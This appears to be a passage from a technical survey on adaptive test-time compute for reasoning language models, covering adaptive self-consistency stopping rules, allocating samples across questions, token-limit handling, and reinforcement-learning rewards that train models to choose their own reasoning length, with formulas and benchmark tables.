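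OS-Pruner penalizes longer reasoning but sets no limit on lost questions. On a third model, already trained to be brief, its chosen setting cut AIME accuracy from 44.4% to 36.9%. An operator could add a limit by training versions with different penalties and testing each on 250 questions, from the lowest penalty to the highest, until one loses more than six.

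## Choose how many separate attempts to sample

The rules so far determine when to end a single trace. An operator can also use tokens to sample several separate attempts, called paths, and must then choose how many.

### Take the commonest answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency, the standard way to combine paths, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The software samples several paths with some randomness, extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one. With 40 paths per question, the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

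The method relies on wrong attempts reaching different answers. Suppose a model correctly gives Allen's age as 109 in four of ten attempts, and the other six give six different wrong answers. A single attempt is right 40% of the time, but the vote returns 109.

The original form of self-consistency samples a fixed number of reasoning paths for each question. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 paths, because accuracy usually levels off quickly.

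### Stop once the vote has settled

If the first few answers all match, sampling more paths rarely changes the result. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) uses this to vary the number of paths. Its method, Adaptive-Consistency, samples one path at a time and stops when the leading answer is likely enough to be the one the model would give most often over many samples.

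The calculation compares only the two commonest answers. Let v₁ be the votes for the leader and v₂ the votes for the runner-up, and assume at the start that every split between them is equally likely. After the votes, the leader's true share θ follows a Beta distribution with parameters v₁ + 1 and v₂ + 1, and sampling stops when

Pr(θ > 0.5) > 0.95

This probability equals the chance that v₁ + v₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most v₁ heads, so we can work it out by hand.

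| Votes so far | Coin tosses | Probability that A leads | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 4 | 1 − 1/16 = 0.94 | Continue |
| A, A, A, A | 5 | 1 − 1/32 = 0.969 | Stop |
| A, A, A, B | 5 | 1 − 6/32 = 0.81 | Continue |
| A, A, A, B, A | 6 | 1 − 7/64 = 0.89 | Continue |
| A, A, A, B, A, A | 7 | 1 − 8/128 = 0.94 | Continue |
| A, A, A, B, A, A, A | 8 | 1 − 9/256 = 0.965 | Stop |

Sampling can stop after four identical answers, but one vote for a different answer, B, raises the minimum from four paths to seven, and two votes for B raise it to ten.

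Aggarwal and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed 40 paths on 13 sets of reasoning questions, and with larger fixed numbers on four sets of programming tasks. On the reasoning questions, the rule used 13 to 16 paths on average and lost at most 0.2 points of accuracy. It used 10 paths with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 22 with Vicuna-13B, a weaker model whose answers were probably more scattered.

A fixed 40 paths is an easy baseline to beat if 5 or 10 already bring most of the gain, so it is more useful to compare methods that use the same average number of paths. At an average of 10 paths per question on GSM8K, the adaptive rule was about 3 points more accurate than a fixed 10.

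The 95% threshold is weaker than it looks because it assumes that every split between the answers is equally likely. On a question where the model gives two answers equally often, the first four paths match 12.5% of the time, and the rule stops even though neither answer is more common overall. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes a rule that stays valid however often the software checks the vote. At the 5% level, that rule can't stop before 53 identical answers, so it never stops early when the limit is 20 paths.

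Later rules changed the stopping condition. As described in *BARS* (2026), ESC stops when all the answers in a recent window agree. According to *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026), ReASC adds the token probabilities of each path to the vote counts, and RASC uses a trained network to evaluate the quality of the reasoning.

### When the attempts agree on a wrong answer

All of these rules estimate whether the vote will change, and they treat a stable vote as a sign that the answer is right. Agreement between separate paths is better evidence than agreement between successive answers in one trace, which share most of their reasoning, as *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out. But the paths still come from the same model, so they share its misconceptions. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, its first four answers will all be that wrong answer in 66% of cases.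 The Beta rule then stops after the fourth answer, because it estimates a 0.969 probability that the vote won't change.

Voting over more attempts can lower accuracy when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. A majority vote over five attempts is right only 32% of the time, and accuracy falls towards zero as the number of attempts grows.

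*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, with 64 samples per question from two small models that don't use long reasoning. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because large gains on a few questions outweighed small losses on many.

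Agreement among samples was a poor guide to which questions to vote on. In the group of questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Bahuguna also tested an adaptive rule that took 8 samples, returned the most common answer if it had at least 75% of the votes, and otherwise voted with 64. It matched the accuracy of always using 64 samples while using 63–71% as many, but it gained almost none of the accuracy that using the best number of votes for each question would have added.

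Skipping the vote altogether would save more than stopping it early. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) notes that cutting five paths to two saves at most a factor of 2.5. But the operator would need a signal that identifies which questions don't need a vote, and Bahuguna's results show that such a signal is hard to find.

Long reasoning makes wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters with thinking on and off, so that the weights stayed the same. He sampled eight answers per question on five benchmarks and computed the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match:

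collision = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give the particular wrong answer a. If five of the eight answers are wrong, three of them 99 and two of them 112, the collision is (6 + 2)/20, or 0.4. The collision was higher with thinking on in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond.

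Thinking also cut the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average, which leaves fewer questions where shared errors can produce a wrong majority. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups, which raised accuracy by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for other models. An operator running a reasoning model on such questions would use eight times the tokens to gain about one point.

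Althoubi tried seven methods of weighting each vote by the model's confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none reliably beat the plain vote.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula that shows why extra votes soon stop helping. If each of N votes is right with probability p, and the votes have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the share of right votes is

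p(1 − p) / N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, eight votes carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and 40 votes as much as 1.95.

Votes from different models are less alike but still far from independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) mixes attempts that reason in text with attempts that write a program, and treats a match between the two kinds as strong evidence that the answer is correct. That seems sensible, since an arithmetic mistake is unlikely to appear in both, though a misreading of the question could.

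### Spend samples where they gain the most

A stopping rule treats each question separately, but an operator with a limit on total spending can move samples between questions. Snell, Lee and colleagues made an early case for this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024). They sorted mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty and chose the best strategy for each level, such as sampling separate attempts or having the model revise one attempt repeatedly. They compared this with best-of-N, which samples N complete answers and returns the one scored highest by a verifier, a model trained to judge solutions. At some budgets, choosing by difficulty matched best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation.

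The saving left out the computation used to estimate each problem's difficulty. Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 samples per problem for that estimate, far more than the strategies went on to use. Extra computation also helped very little on the hardest problems.

Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, replaced those samples with a prediction. As in Sonata, a small network reads the hidden states before the model writes anything, but this one estimates how much each further attempt would help. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q and a checker can recognise a right answer, then after b attempts the next one adds

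gain = q(1 − q)^b

The software assigns samples one at a time, each to the question with the largest gain. For example, it might have six samples to share among three hypothetical questions with success rates of 90%, 30% and 0%.

| Question | Gains of successive samples | Two samples each | Largest gain first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (q = 0.9) | 0.90, 0.09, 0.009 | 99% | 2 samples, 99% |
| Middling (q = 0.3) | 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 | 51% | 4 samples, 76% |
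| Impossible (q = 0) | 0 | 0% | 0 samples, 0% |
| Expected right answers | | 1.50 | 1.75 |

This is the same idea as the token price λ that Zhai and colleagues used, because each sample must add at least as much as the last one drawn elsewhere.

It is also fragile. If the predictor gives the impossible question a success rate of 1% instead of zero, that question's gains start at 0.01 and hardly fall, because each failure barely changes the estimate. After the other two questions have received 12 samples between them, the next 11 all go to the impossible one.

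Damani and colleagues saw this happen on programming problems, half of which their model never solved. Their method beat giving every question the same number of samples when the budget was small, but did worse when it was large. A more cautious version, which groups questions with similar predictions and gives each group one budget, beat the equal split at every budget. On mathematics, where the model failed completely on only 5% of problems, both versions matched the equal split with 25–50% fewer samples once the budget reached about eight per question.

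Those savings require a checker that always picks out a right answer if one exists. That is a reasonable assumption for programs, which come with tests. The formula doesn't hold for voting, because another sample can turn a right result into a wrong one.

Later studies found that the best way to use the samples varies. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that it depends heavily on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared strategies on eight open models and four sets of questions and found that none was best in every case. An operator therefore has to repeat the comparison for each model. For voting, *Strategic Self-Consistency* describes two methods, BlendASC and DSC, that also divide one budget across a set of questions according to each question's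 uncertainty or estimated difficulty.

### An adaptive number against a fixed eight

A fair test of an adaptive number of attempts has to keep the voting method the same, or gains from better voting could be mistaken for gains from a better budget. Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026) ran such a test in *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling*. Their controller scores each question on features such as its length, its mathematical symbols and the number of reasoning steps it seems to need. Hand-written rules then turn the scores into a budget of one to eight attempts, so anyone can see why a question received its number.

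They compared it with always sampling eight attempts on GSM8K and on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They used both a plain majority vote and a ranked vote, which gives more weight to answers the model wrote with higher probability.

| Model, questions and vote | Fixed eight | Adaptive | Mean attempts, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K, majority | 72.5% | 72.3% | 7.65 |
| Phi-3-mini, MATH, majority | 57.4% | 58.5% | 6.90 |
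| Phi-3-mini, MATH, ranked | 58.5% | 56.9% | 7.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH, ranked | 31.5% | 29.3% | 6.85 |

The savings range from 4% to 14%, and accuracy moves by up to two points in either direction. With 1,319 questions per benchmark, most of these differences could be noise.

A fixed number of attempts slightly below eight might have saved as much. In a separate run on MATH, Phi-3-mini scored 54.3% with five attempts and 57.4% with eight. Giving eight attempts to a random 69% of the questions and five to the rest would yield an expected score of 56.4% at an average of 7.07 attempts. The controller scored 57.0% at the same average, about eight more right answers out of 1,319.

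For the weaker model, choosing among the answers was a bigger problem than the number of attempts. In a run on GSM8K with up to 32 attempts, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced at least one right answer on 88.7% of the questions, but the vote picked the right one on only 64.5%.

Chang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BOSS*, address that problem by letting the software spend tokens on choosing. Each question has a hard limit that covers every token the model reads or writes. After each attempt, the software does one of the following:

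- It returns the leading answer if that answer has a large enough share of the votes and a clear lead.
- If recent attempts have brought few new answers and no answer dominates, it has the same model compare the competing solutions in pairs, up to three times per pair and in random order.
- Otherwise it samples another attempt.

With a limit of 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 60.5% over four benchmarks with BOSS and 58.6% with Adaptive-Consistency. Nearly all of the gain came from BOSS's comparisons. When Chang and colleagues kept the same sampled attempts and changed only the method for choosing among them, voting scored 58.4% and BOSS's method scored 60.5%. When the vote was wrong but one of the attempts was right, the comparisons corrected 25% of the errors. They also changed 2% of the vote's correct answers to wrong ones.

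However, Adaptive-Consistency often stops well short of the limit, so methods with the same limit can use different numbers of tokens. At about 2,500 tokens per question, Adaptive-Consistency scored 58.6% and BOSS scored 58.4%. BOSS was clearly ahead only when it had enough tokens left for repeated comparisons. At about 3,850 tokens, BOSS scored 60.3%, compared with 58.9% for a method that makes the same kind of comparisons on a fixed schedule.

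### Attempts that run past the limit

A token limit usually falls partway through an attempt, so the software needs a rule for that attempt. BOSS never starts an attempt that might exceed the limit. If a question has 200 tokens, an attempt may use up to 1,024 and the limit is 4,000, the software samples again only if it has used 2,776 tokens or fewer. This works for short attempts, but with reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens, a limit of 4,000 would allow no attempts.

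The alternatives are to cut the attempt off at the limit or to let it finish. *Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compares them on 19,200 recorded traces of gpt-oss-20b, covering 120 competition problems at two settings labelled low and high. The software takes attempts in a random order, up to 16 per problem, and the commonest answer among the finished ones wins. These are the results:

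| Setting and limit | Cut off: accuracy | Mean tokens | Allowed to finish: accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 4,000 | 37.3% | about 4,000 | 50.1% | 7,485 |
| High, 4,000 | 18.5% | 4,000 | 61.6% | 18,729 |
| High, 16,000 | 47.2% | 16,000 | 62.4% | about 26,400 |
| High, 32,000 | 62.0% | 31,867 | 63.3% | about 38,000 |

Voting explains little of the 43-point gap at the high setting with a 4,000-token limit. When the software cut attempts off, 80.5% of the problems ended with no answer, and 86% of the tokens went into unfinished attempts that didn't count. When the software let attempts finish, it usually ran only one per problem and used nearly five times the nominal limit on average. In 32% of cases, the first attempt hit a cap of 32,768 tokens and gave no usable answer.

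At the high setting, a 4,000-token limit with finishing allowed scored 61.6% and actually used 18,729 tokens, while a strict 32,000-token limit scored 62.0% and used 31,867. Most of the extra 13,000 tokens went to further attempts that hardly changed the result. The replay counted only finished attempts, but budget forcing, which closes a cut-off trace and forces an answer, would probably have recovered some of the lost ones.

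An extra attempt also lowered accuracy in one case. At the low setting with a limit of 32,000, the final attempt slightly raised the share of problems with at least one right answer. But it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points when the software returned the answer with the highest average log-probability instead of taking a vote, because that attempt's answer was sometimes wrong but scored highest.

### Tokens saved and time lost

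Separate attempts don't depend on each other, so the software can run them all at once, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. If the software instead checks each answer before sampling the next, it saves tokens, but the user waits longer because the attempts run one after another.

The recorded attempt at the question about Allen's age took 1,065 tokens, or about 21 seconds at 50 tokens per second. For attempts of that length, the table compares sampling a fixed eight with using the Beta rule, on a question where the first four answers agree and on one where a single early answer differs.

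| Plan | First four agree | One of the first four differs, then three more agree |
|---|---|---|
| Eight at once | 8,520 tokens, 21 seconds | 8,520 tokens, 21 seconds |
| Beta rule, one at a time | 4,260 tokens, 85 seconds | 7,455 tokens, 149 seconds |
| Beta rule, in batches | 4,260 tokens, 21 seconds | 7,455 tokens, 43 seconds |

Each batch is as large as it can be without wasting a sample, so the batched version uses exactly as many attempts as the sequential one, but its waiting time depends only on the number of rounds. The rule can never stop before four answers, so the software starts four together. After A, A, A, B, the rule needs at least three more answers, so the software starts three. Controllers that choose the number before sampling, such as the ones from Kashaniyan and Jannesari and from Damani and colleagues, can run every attempt in a single round.

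Real attempts vary in length. First Finish Search, one of the methods that Chang and colleagues tested, starts several attempts at once and returns the first answer to arrive, so it doesn't wait for the slowest. The abandoned attempts still use tokens. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the method averaged 56.6% over the four benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for a vote that sampled until it ran out of tokens. With 2,000 tokens per question, First Finish Search had the best GSM8K score of any method tested, for both the 8-billion-parameter and the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

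## Train the model to choose its own effort

The rules so far act on the model from outside, and most of them need extra readings or extra attempts while it runs. Training can instead teach the model to decide how much to reason. Most methods use reinforcement learning, so what the model learns about length depends on the reward. Aggarwal and Welleck's rewards taught a model to keep to a length it was given, while the rewards in this section are meant to teach it to choose the length itself.

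### The same price for every token

The simplest design subtracts a length penalty from the usual reward:

reward = [correct] − w × (reasoning tokens / L)

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* with w = 0.3 and L = 8,192, so 1,000 tokens lowered the reward by about 0.04. Three invented questions show how it works. The last two columns give the expected reward for a short and a long attempt.

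| Question | Right after 500 tokens | Right after 8,000 | Reward, 500 | Reward, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 92% | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Hard | 10% | 70% | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Very hard | 2% | 25% | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The model gets more reward by giving up on the very hard question, although it could solve it one time in four. With w at 0.1, the long attempt would get 0.15 and the short one 0.01, so the model would keep trying. But the advantage of a short attempt on the easy question would also shrink, from 0.25 to 0.07. The weight w plays the same role as the token price λ, and an operator who values tokens at the rate w sets should want the model to give up. This becomes a problem when someone picks w to shorten reasoning on easy questions and doesn't check the hard ones.

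Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with this reward for 1,200 steps:

| | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8%, 5,553 tokens | 30.0%, 13,298 tokens |
| After 400 steps | 86.8%, 3,279 tokens | 30.0%, 11,643 tokens |
| After 1,200 steps | 68.0%, 561 tokens | 0.0%, 1,810 tokens |

Putting these averages into the reward formula gives a rough idea of what went wrong. On AIME, the reward rises from −0.19 to −0.13 to −0.07, so the token penalty favours giving up. On MATH-500, the reward rises from 0.68 to 0.75, then falls to 0.66. Training was supposed to increase the reward, but the final model scores lower there than the original, so the token penalty can't be the whole explanation.

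### Why training overshoots

Lee and colleagues blame a step in GRPO, the training algorithm behind most of these methods. GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and scores each attempt against the others:

score = (reward − group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a group has only two attempts, both wrong, of 3,000 and 3,010 tokens. Their rewards differ by less than 0.0004. After the division, the scores are +1 and −1, the same as if one attempt had been right and the other wrong. The weight w cancels out, so even a tiny penalty pushes the model hard towards shorter wrong answers. In the experiments, a weight of 0.01 on wrong answers caused a collapse. Lee and colleagues also argue that the scores grow without limit as the lengths converge. That can't be right, since no score in their groups of 16 can exceed about 4, but the cancellation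 is harmful enough on its own.

An obvious remedy is to apply the length reward only to right answers. One training run with that change reached 84.4% on MATH-500 with 2,255 tokens, but a second run, identical except for its random seed, collapsed to 59.6% with 591 tokens. Lee and colleagues therefore added a controller called ACOER. The length weight starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at a time, but shrinks by 5% whenever recent accuracy has dropped by two points or more. With ACOER, the model kept 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, although accuracy on level 5, the hardest, fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Training on correctness alone had already cut the tokens to 4,091 without reducing accuracy. Lee and colleagues didn't compare any of these methods with a fixed cap.

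Other developers vary the length penalty from question to question. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on right answers by s^γ, where s is the share of attempts that solved the question and γ is a constant. With γ at 1, right answers to a question solved in 4 of 16 attempts get a quarter of the penalty. Attempts that reach the maximum length always get the full penalty. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) has the same aim, and the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes variants that adjust the penalty's weight as accuracy changes.

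A simple length penalty can also work. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports shorter answers and steady accuracy on MATH-500 with a penalty weight of 0.1. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) truncates long responses during training and cuts length by over 70%. It attributes the accuracy losses in earlier work to poor optimisation. It also normalises rewards across a batch, which probably avoids the problem with two wrong answers.

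### Think or skip thinking

Instead of pricing each token, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, reward the model for skipping its reasoning altogether. If the first token is the end-of-thinking marker, the model goes straight to its solution. The score is

score = [correct] + δ × [skipped thinking] − (original model's accuracy on this question)

with δ normally at 0.05. The last term is the same in both modes, so the model gains from skipping when its chance of being right without thinking is less than 5 points below its chance with thinking. This is close to the value of continuing, measured before the first token. It also covers hopeless questions, since a model that fails either way earns the bonus by failing quickly.

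Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen models distilled from R1 on 40,000 mathematics problems.

| Model and questions | Original, always thinking | Original, never thinking | AdaptThink | Share skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 79.0%, 978 tokens | 69.8%, 280 | 83.1%, 480 | 87% |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 80.6%, 4,887 | 67.2%, 658 | 82.0%, 1,782 | 77% |
| 1.5 billion, AIME 2024 | 29.4%, 12,073 | 14.0%, 2,190 | 31.0%, 6,679 | 40% |
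| 7 billion, GSM8K | 87.9%, 682 | 85.1%, 283 | 91.0%, 309 | 99.6% |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 90.2%, 3,674 | 80.6%, 697 | 92.0%, 1,875 | 77% |
| 7 billion, AIME 2024 | 53.5%, 10,306 | 24.2%, 1,929 | 55.6%, 8,599 | 6% |

The comparison covers the two extremes but no fixed cap in between, and only one of the two models had extra training. When Zhang and colleagues set δ to zero, the smaller model's average accuracy rose by 5.5 points and its token use fell by 33%. With δ at 0.05, accuracy rose by 2.4 points and token use fell by 53%. So the training itself raised accuracy, and adding the bonus shortened responses further but reduced the gain.

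A larger bonus causes the same problem as the length penalty. At δ = 0.1, the smaller model skipped thinking on 84% of its AIME attempts, and its accuracy fell to 26.7%, below the original model's 29.4%.

### Choose between three modes

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, add a middle option. The model begins its response with NoThink, Short or Long, and a right answer n tokens later earns

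- NoThink: 1.3 × 0.99984ⁿ
- Short: 1.2 × 0.99994ⁿ
- Long: 1.0

A wrong answer gets no reward, and a response that doesn't specify a mode loses 0.5. For a correct answer, NoThink gives the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, Short from there to about 3,000, and Long beyond that. During training, a NoThink answer counts as wrong if it comes after 1,024 tokens, as does a Short answer after 3,000.

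Kassenaar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They also trained three versions that always used the same mode, which makes this one of the few studies with a fixed-budget baseline. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

| | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6%, 4,743 tokens | 83.1%, 1,930 tokens |
| Always NoThink | 66.8%, 1,096 | 75.7%, 336 |
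| Always Short | 72.7%, 2,030 | 75.6%, 440 |
| Always Long | 80.2%, 4,507 | 83.7%, 1,665 |
| Free choice | 78.2%, 2,810 | 78.1%, 459 |

On MATH-500, sending a random 31% of questions to the Long model and the rest to the Short model would use as many tokens as letting the model choose freely. This random mix would score about 75%, so the model's choices add about 3 points. On GSM8K, a similar mix of the NoThink and Long models would score about 76.4%, and the choices add less than 2 points. Compared with the original model, the free choice scores 5 points lower on GSM8K but uses 1,471 fewer tokens per question. On AIME, it uses only 13% fewer tokens, with about the same accuracy.

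These baselines are separately trained models, so the table doesn't show how letting the model choose its own effort compares with stopping the original model at 2,810 tokens.

### How a model ends up with one mode

When a model is trained to choose between modes, it can collapse into always picking the same one. If one mode has a small advantage, the model chooses it more often, so training reinforces it more often. Eventually the other modes disappear from the samples, and training can't correct them because the model never tries them.

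A reasoning model starts out close to that state, because it almost never skips its reasoning. During training, Zhang and colleagues therefore force half of the attempts to start with the end-of-thinking marker and the other half with a word such as "Alright", so the model keeps learning from both. When they trained with ordinary GRPO instead, the model never learned to skip its reasoning, and its responses on MATH-500 stayed above about 3,500 tokens.

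Kassenaar and colleagues use several remedies together. For the first 45 of 90 training steps, they force some attempts into each mode. They remove the division by the standard deviation, for the same reason that Lee and colleagues distrust it. They also add a balance term:

score ← score + (1/3 − share of free attempts that chose this mode)

If six of eight attempts chose Short, each Short attempt would lose 0.42. To avoid punishing right answers, they apply reductions only to wrong attempts and increases only to right ones. They phase the term out by step 85. Training ended five steps later with a mix of about 20% NoThink, 32% Short and 47% Long, which is a short test of whether the mix would last without the term.

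An earlier version with two modes and no caps failed on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It collapsed within 30 to 50 steps under every setting. Responses labelled Short averaged about 1,000 tokens, the same as Long ones, so the label no longer indicated length. Forcing the lengths apart didn't help. Correct answers were short at both difficulty levels, and using more tokens didn't correct the wrong ones. Adapting the budget could not improve results on these puzzles, so preventing the collapse would not have made the choice of mode useful.

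### Name a difficulty that the user can override

In *AdaCtrl* (2025), Huang, Wang and colleagues make the choice visible. Each response begins with the tag "[Easy]" or "[Hard]", and a user who wants a particular amount of reasoning can supply the tag instead. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, and fine-tuned it on 4,000 short solutions of its own and 4,000 long ones from R1. Reinforcement learning on 30,000 problems followed, with the reward

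reward = (1 if right, −1 if wrong) + 0.5 × tag reward + 0.5 × length reward

The tag reward is 1 if the tag matches the model's own results, 0 if it doesn't and −1 if the tag is missing. A question counts as easy if the model answers it correctly in more than a set share of 16 attempts. The length reward applies only to responses tagged "[Easy]" and falls from 1 towards 0 as the response's length approaches that of the longest in its group.

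| | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 7.1%, 1,174 tokens | 73.0%, 629 | 91.6%, 273 |
| Same model trained on long traces only | 17.5%, 17,924 | 66.8%, 8,422 | 88.9%, 3,897 |
| AdaCtrl, model picks the tag | 19.2%, 15,749 | 74.0%, 3,196 | 91.0%, 349 |
| AdaCtrl, always "[Easy]" | 10.0%, 896 | 70.8%, 653 | 90.8%, 314 |
| AdaCtrl, always "[Hard]" | 22.1%, 16,115 | 71.2%, 5,960 | 92.6%, 2,058 |

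Huang and colleagues compare AdaCtrl mainly with the model trained on long traces, which makes the reduction in tokens look large, up to 91% on GSM8K. The untrained model is a harder baseline to beat, since it was about as accurate as AdaCtrl on MATH-500 with a fifth of the tokens. Long reasoning therefore helped only on the competition problems.

Forcing either tag fixes the effort setting but does not cap tokens. On MATH-500, letting the model choose worked better than forcing either tag. The special rewards account for only part of this result, since the same fine-tuned model trained on correctness alone reached 73.0% with 3,798 tokens. In a later version, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter model.

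The tag has one clear weakness as a guide to how much to think. A question that the model never solves counts as hard, so the reward encourages "[Hard]" without encouraging a shorter or longer response.

### Practise with several budgets at once

Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Budget Policy Optimization for Adaptive Reasoning*, avoid separate modes. For each training problem, the model makes 16 attempts in four groups, and each group's reasoning starts with a sentence promising an answer within 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 2,560 tokens. For a group with budget b, a right answer n tokens long earns

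- within the budget: β × cos(πb / 2L)
- over the budget: β × cos(πn / 2L) − α × |n − b|

where L is the maximum length, 4,096 in training, and α and β are constants. A wrong answer earns nothing. With β at 1, a right answer within budget earns 0.98 in the 512-token group and 0.56 in the 2,560-token group. Short solutions therefore earn more on problems they can solve, while the longer groups keep the model practising longer reasoning on the rest. At run time, the model gets no budget and decides for itself.

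On four sets of mathematics problems, the method raised accuracy from 56.3% to 59.4% and cut token use from 7,921 to 3,120 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Lyu and colleagues ran more comparisons on DeepScaleR, another model of the same size. The averages for the ordinary and single-curve rewards are calculated from their results on each set.

| Training of DeepScaleR | Accuracy | Tokens |
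|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 4,744 |
| Ordinary reward for right answers | 61.5% | 2,437 |
| One length curve for all attempts | 56.5% | 1,150 |
| One budget of 1,536 tokens | 59.8% | 1,842 |
| Four budgets | 63.7% | 2,364 |
| Maximum-length version of Aggarwal and Welleck's L1 | 60.4% | 2,547 |

With the single length curve, responses collapsed to only 478 tokens per question on MATH-500. The ordinary reward nearly halved the tokens even though it has no length term, probably because a response that exceeds the 4,096-token training window earns nothing. The four budgets then added 2.2 points of accuracy, mostly from AIME 2025, where the difference is two problems out of 30.

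L1, in the last row, is a fixed-budget baseline. It used about 3,200 tokens on both MATH-500 and AIME 2025. The four-budget model used 1,818 on MATH-500 and 3,988 on AIME 2025, which is how an adaptive budget should vary.

### Reward the model for stopping when more work won't pay

The designs above mostly treat hard questions as ones that need more tokens. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nice Fold or Hero Call*, separate hard questions that the model can solve from those it can't. Their method, Budget-Efficient Thinking or BET, has the model write down its estimated chance of success and a planned budget before it starts reasoning. It may also decline to answer. The model makes 16 attempts at each training problem, and the reward has three parts:

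1. **Result.** A right answer earns 1. A wrong one loses an amount that grows with its length. Declining earns a small bonus δ if none of the attempts succeeded, and brings a much larger penalty if any of them did.
2. **Length.** A right answer earns up to 0.3 extra for being shorter than the reference length, which is the average of the shortest 30% of right attempts. If the reference is 2,000 tokens, an answer after 1,000 earns 0.15 extra. An answer after 3,000 loses nothing.
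3. **Estimates.** The model loses points when its estimated chance and planned budget differ from what the 16 attempts showed.

The second part protects hard questions. If every correct attempt takes 9,000 tokens, the reference is 9,000 and training doesn't push the model to finish sooner.

Zhou and colleagues trained three models on 20,000 mathematics problems. The mathematics columns average four benchmarks, including MATH-500 and AIME 2025. The other columns average GPQA Diamond, a set of narrative puzzles and a set of LSAT logic problems. Declining to answer counts as a wrong answer, and δ is 0.1.

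| Model | Mathematics, before | After | Other subjects, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.6%, 10,500 tokens | 74.9%, 4,600 | 62.4%, 6,600 | 63.5%, 2,900 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 61.2%, 8,500 | 64.4%, 4,100 | 38.8%, 5,500 | 39.8%, 2,300 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 68.0%, 7,400 | 69.7%, 3,900 | 45.5%, 4,900 | 47.6%, 2,300 |

The average saving is 54%. The eight rival methods include a plain length penalty and DEER, which scored 75.1% on mathematics with Qwen3-4B but used 8,300 tokens. None of the eight is a fixed token cap.

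To see where the savings came from, Zhou and colleagues sorted olympiad problems by how many of 16 attempts the original Qwen3-4B got right. The table gives tokens as a share of what the original model used.

| Original model's attempts | Plain length penalty | BET |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 50% | 44% |
| Some right | 85% | 70% |
| None right | 81% | 8% |
| Net change in right answers where some were right | −47 | +48 |

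Results on real problems match the invented example at the start of this section. The length penalty shortened reasoning most on easy questions, barely shortened it on questions the model could not solve, and lost correct answers on questions the model could sometimes solve. BET declined 86% of the time on questions the original model never solved, and under 1% of the time on those it had solved at least once.

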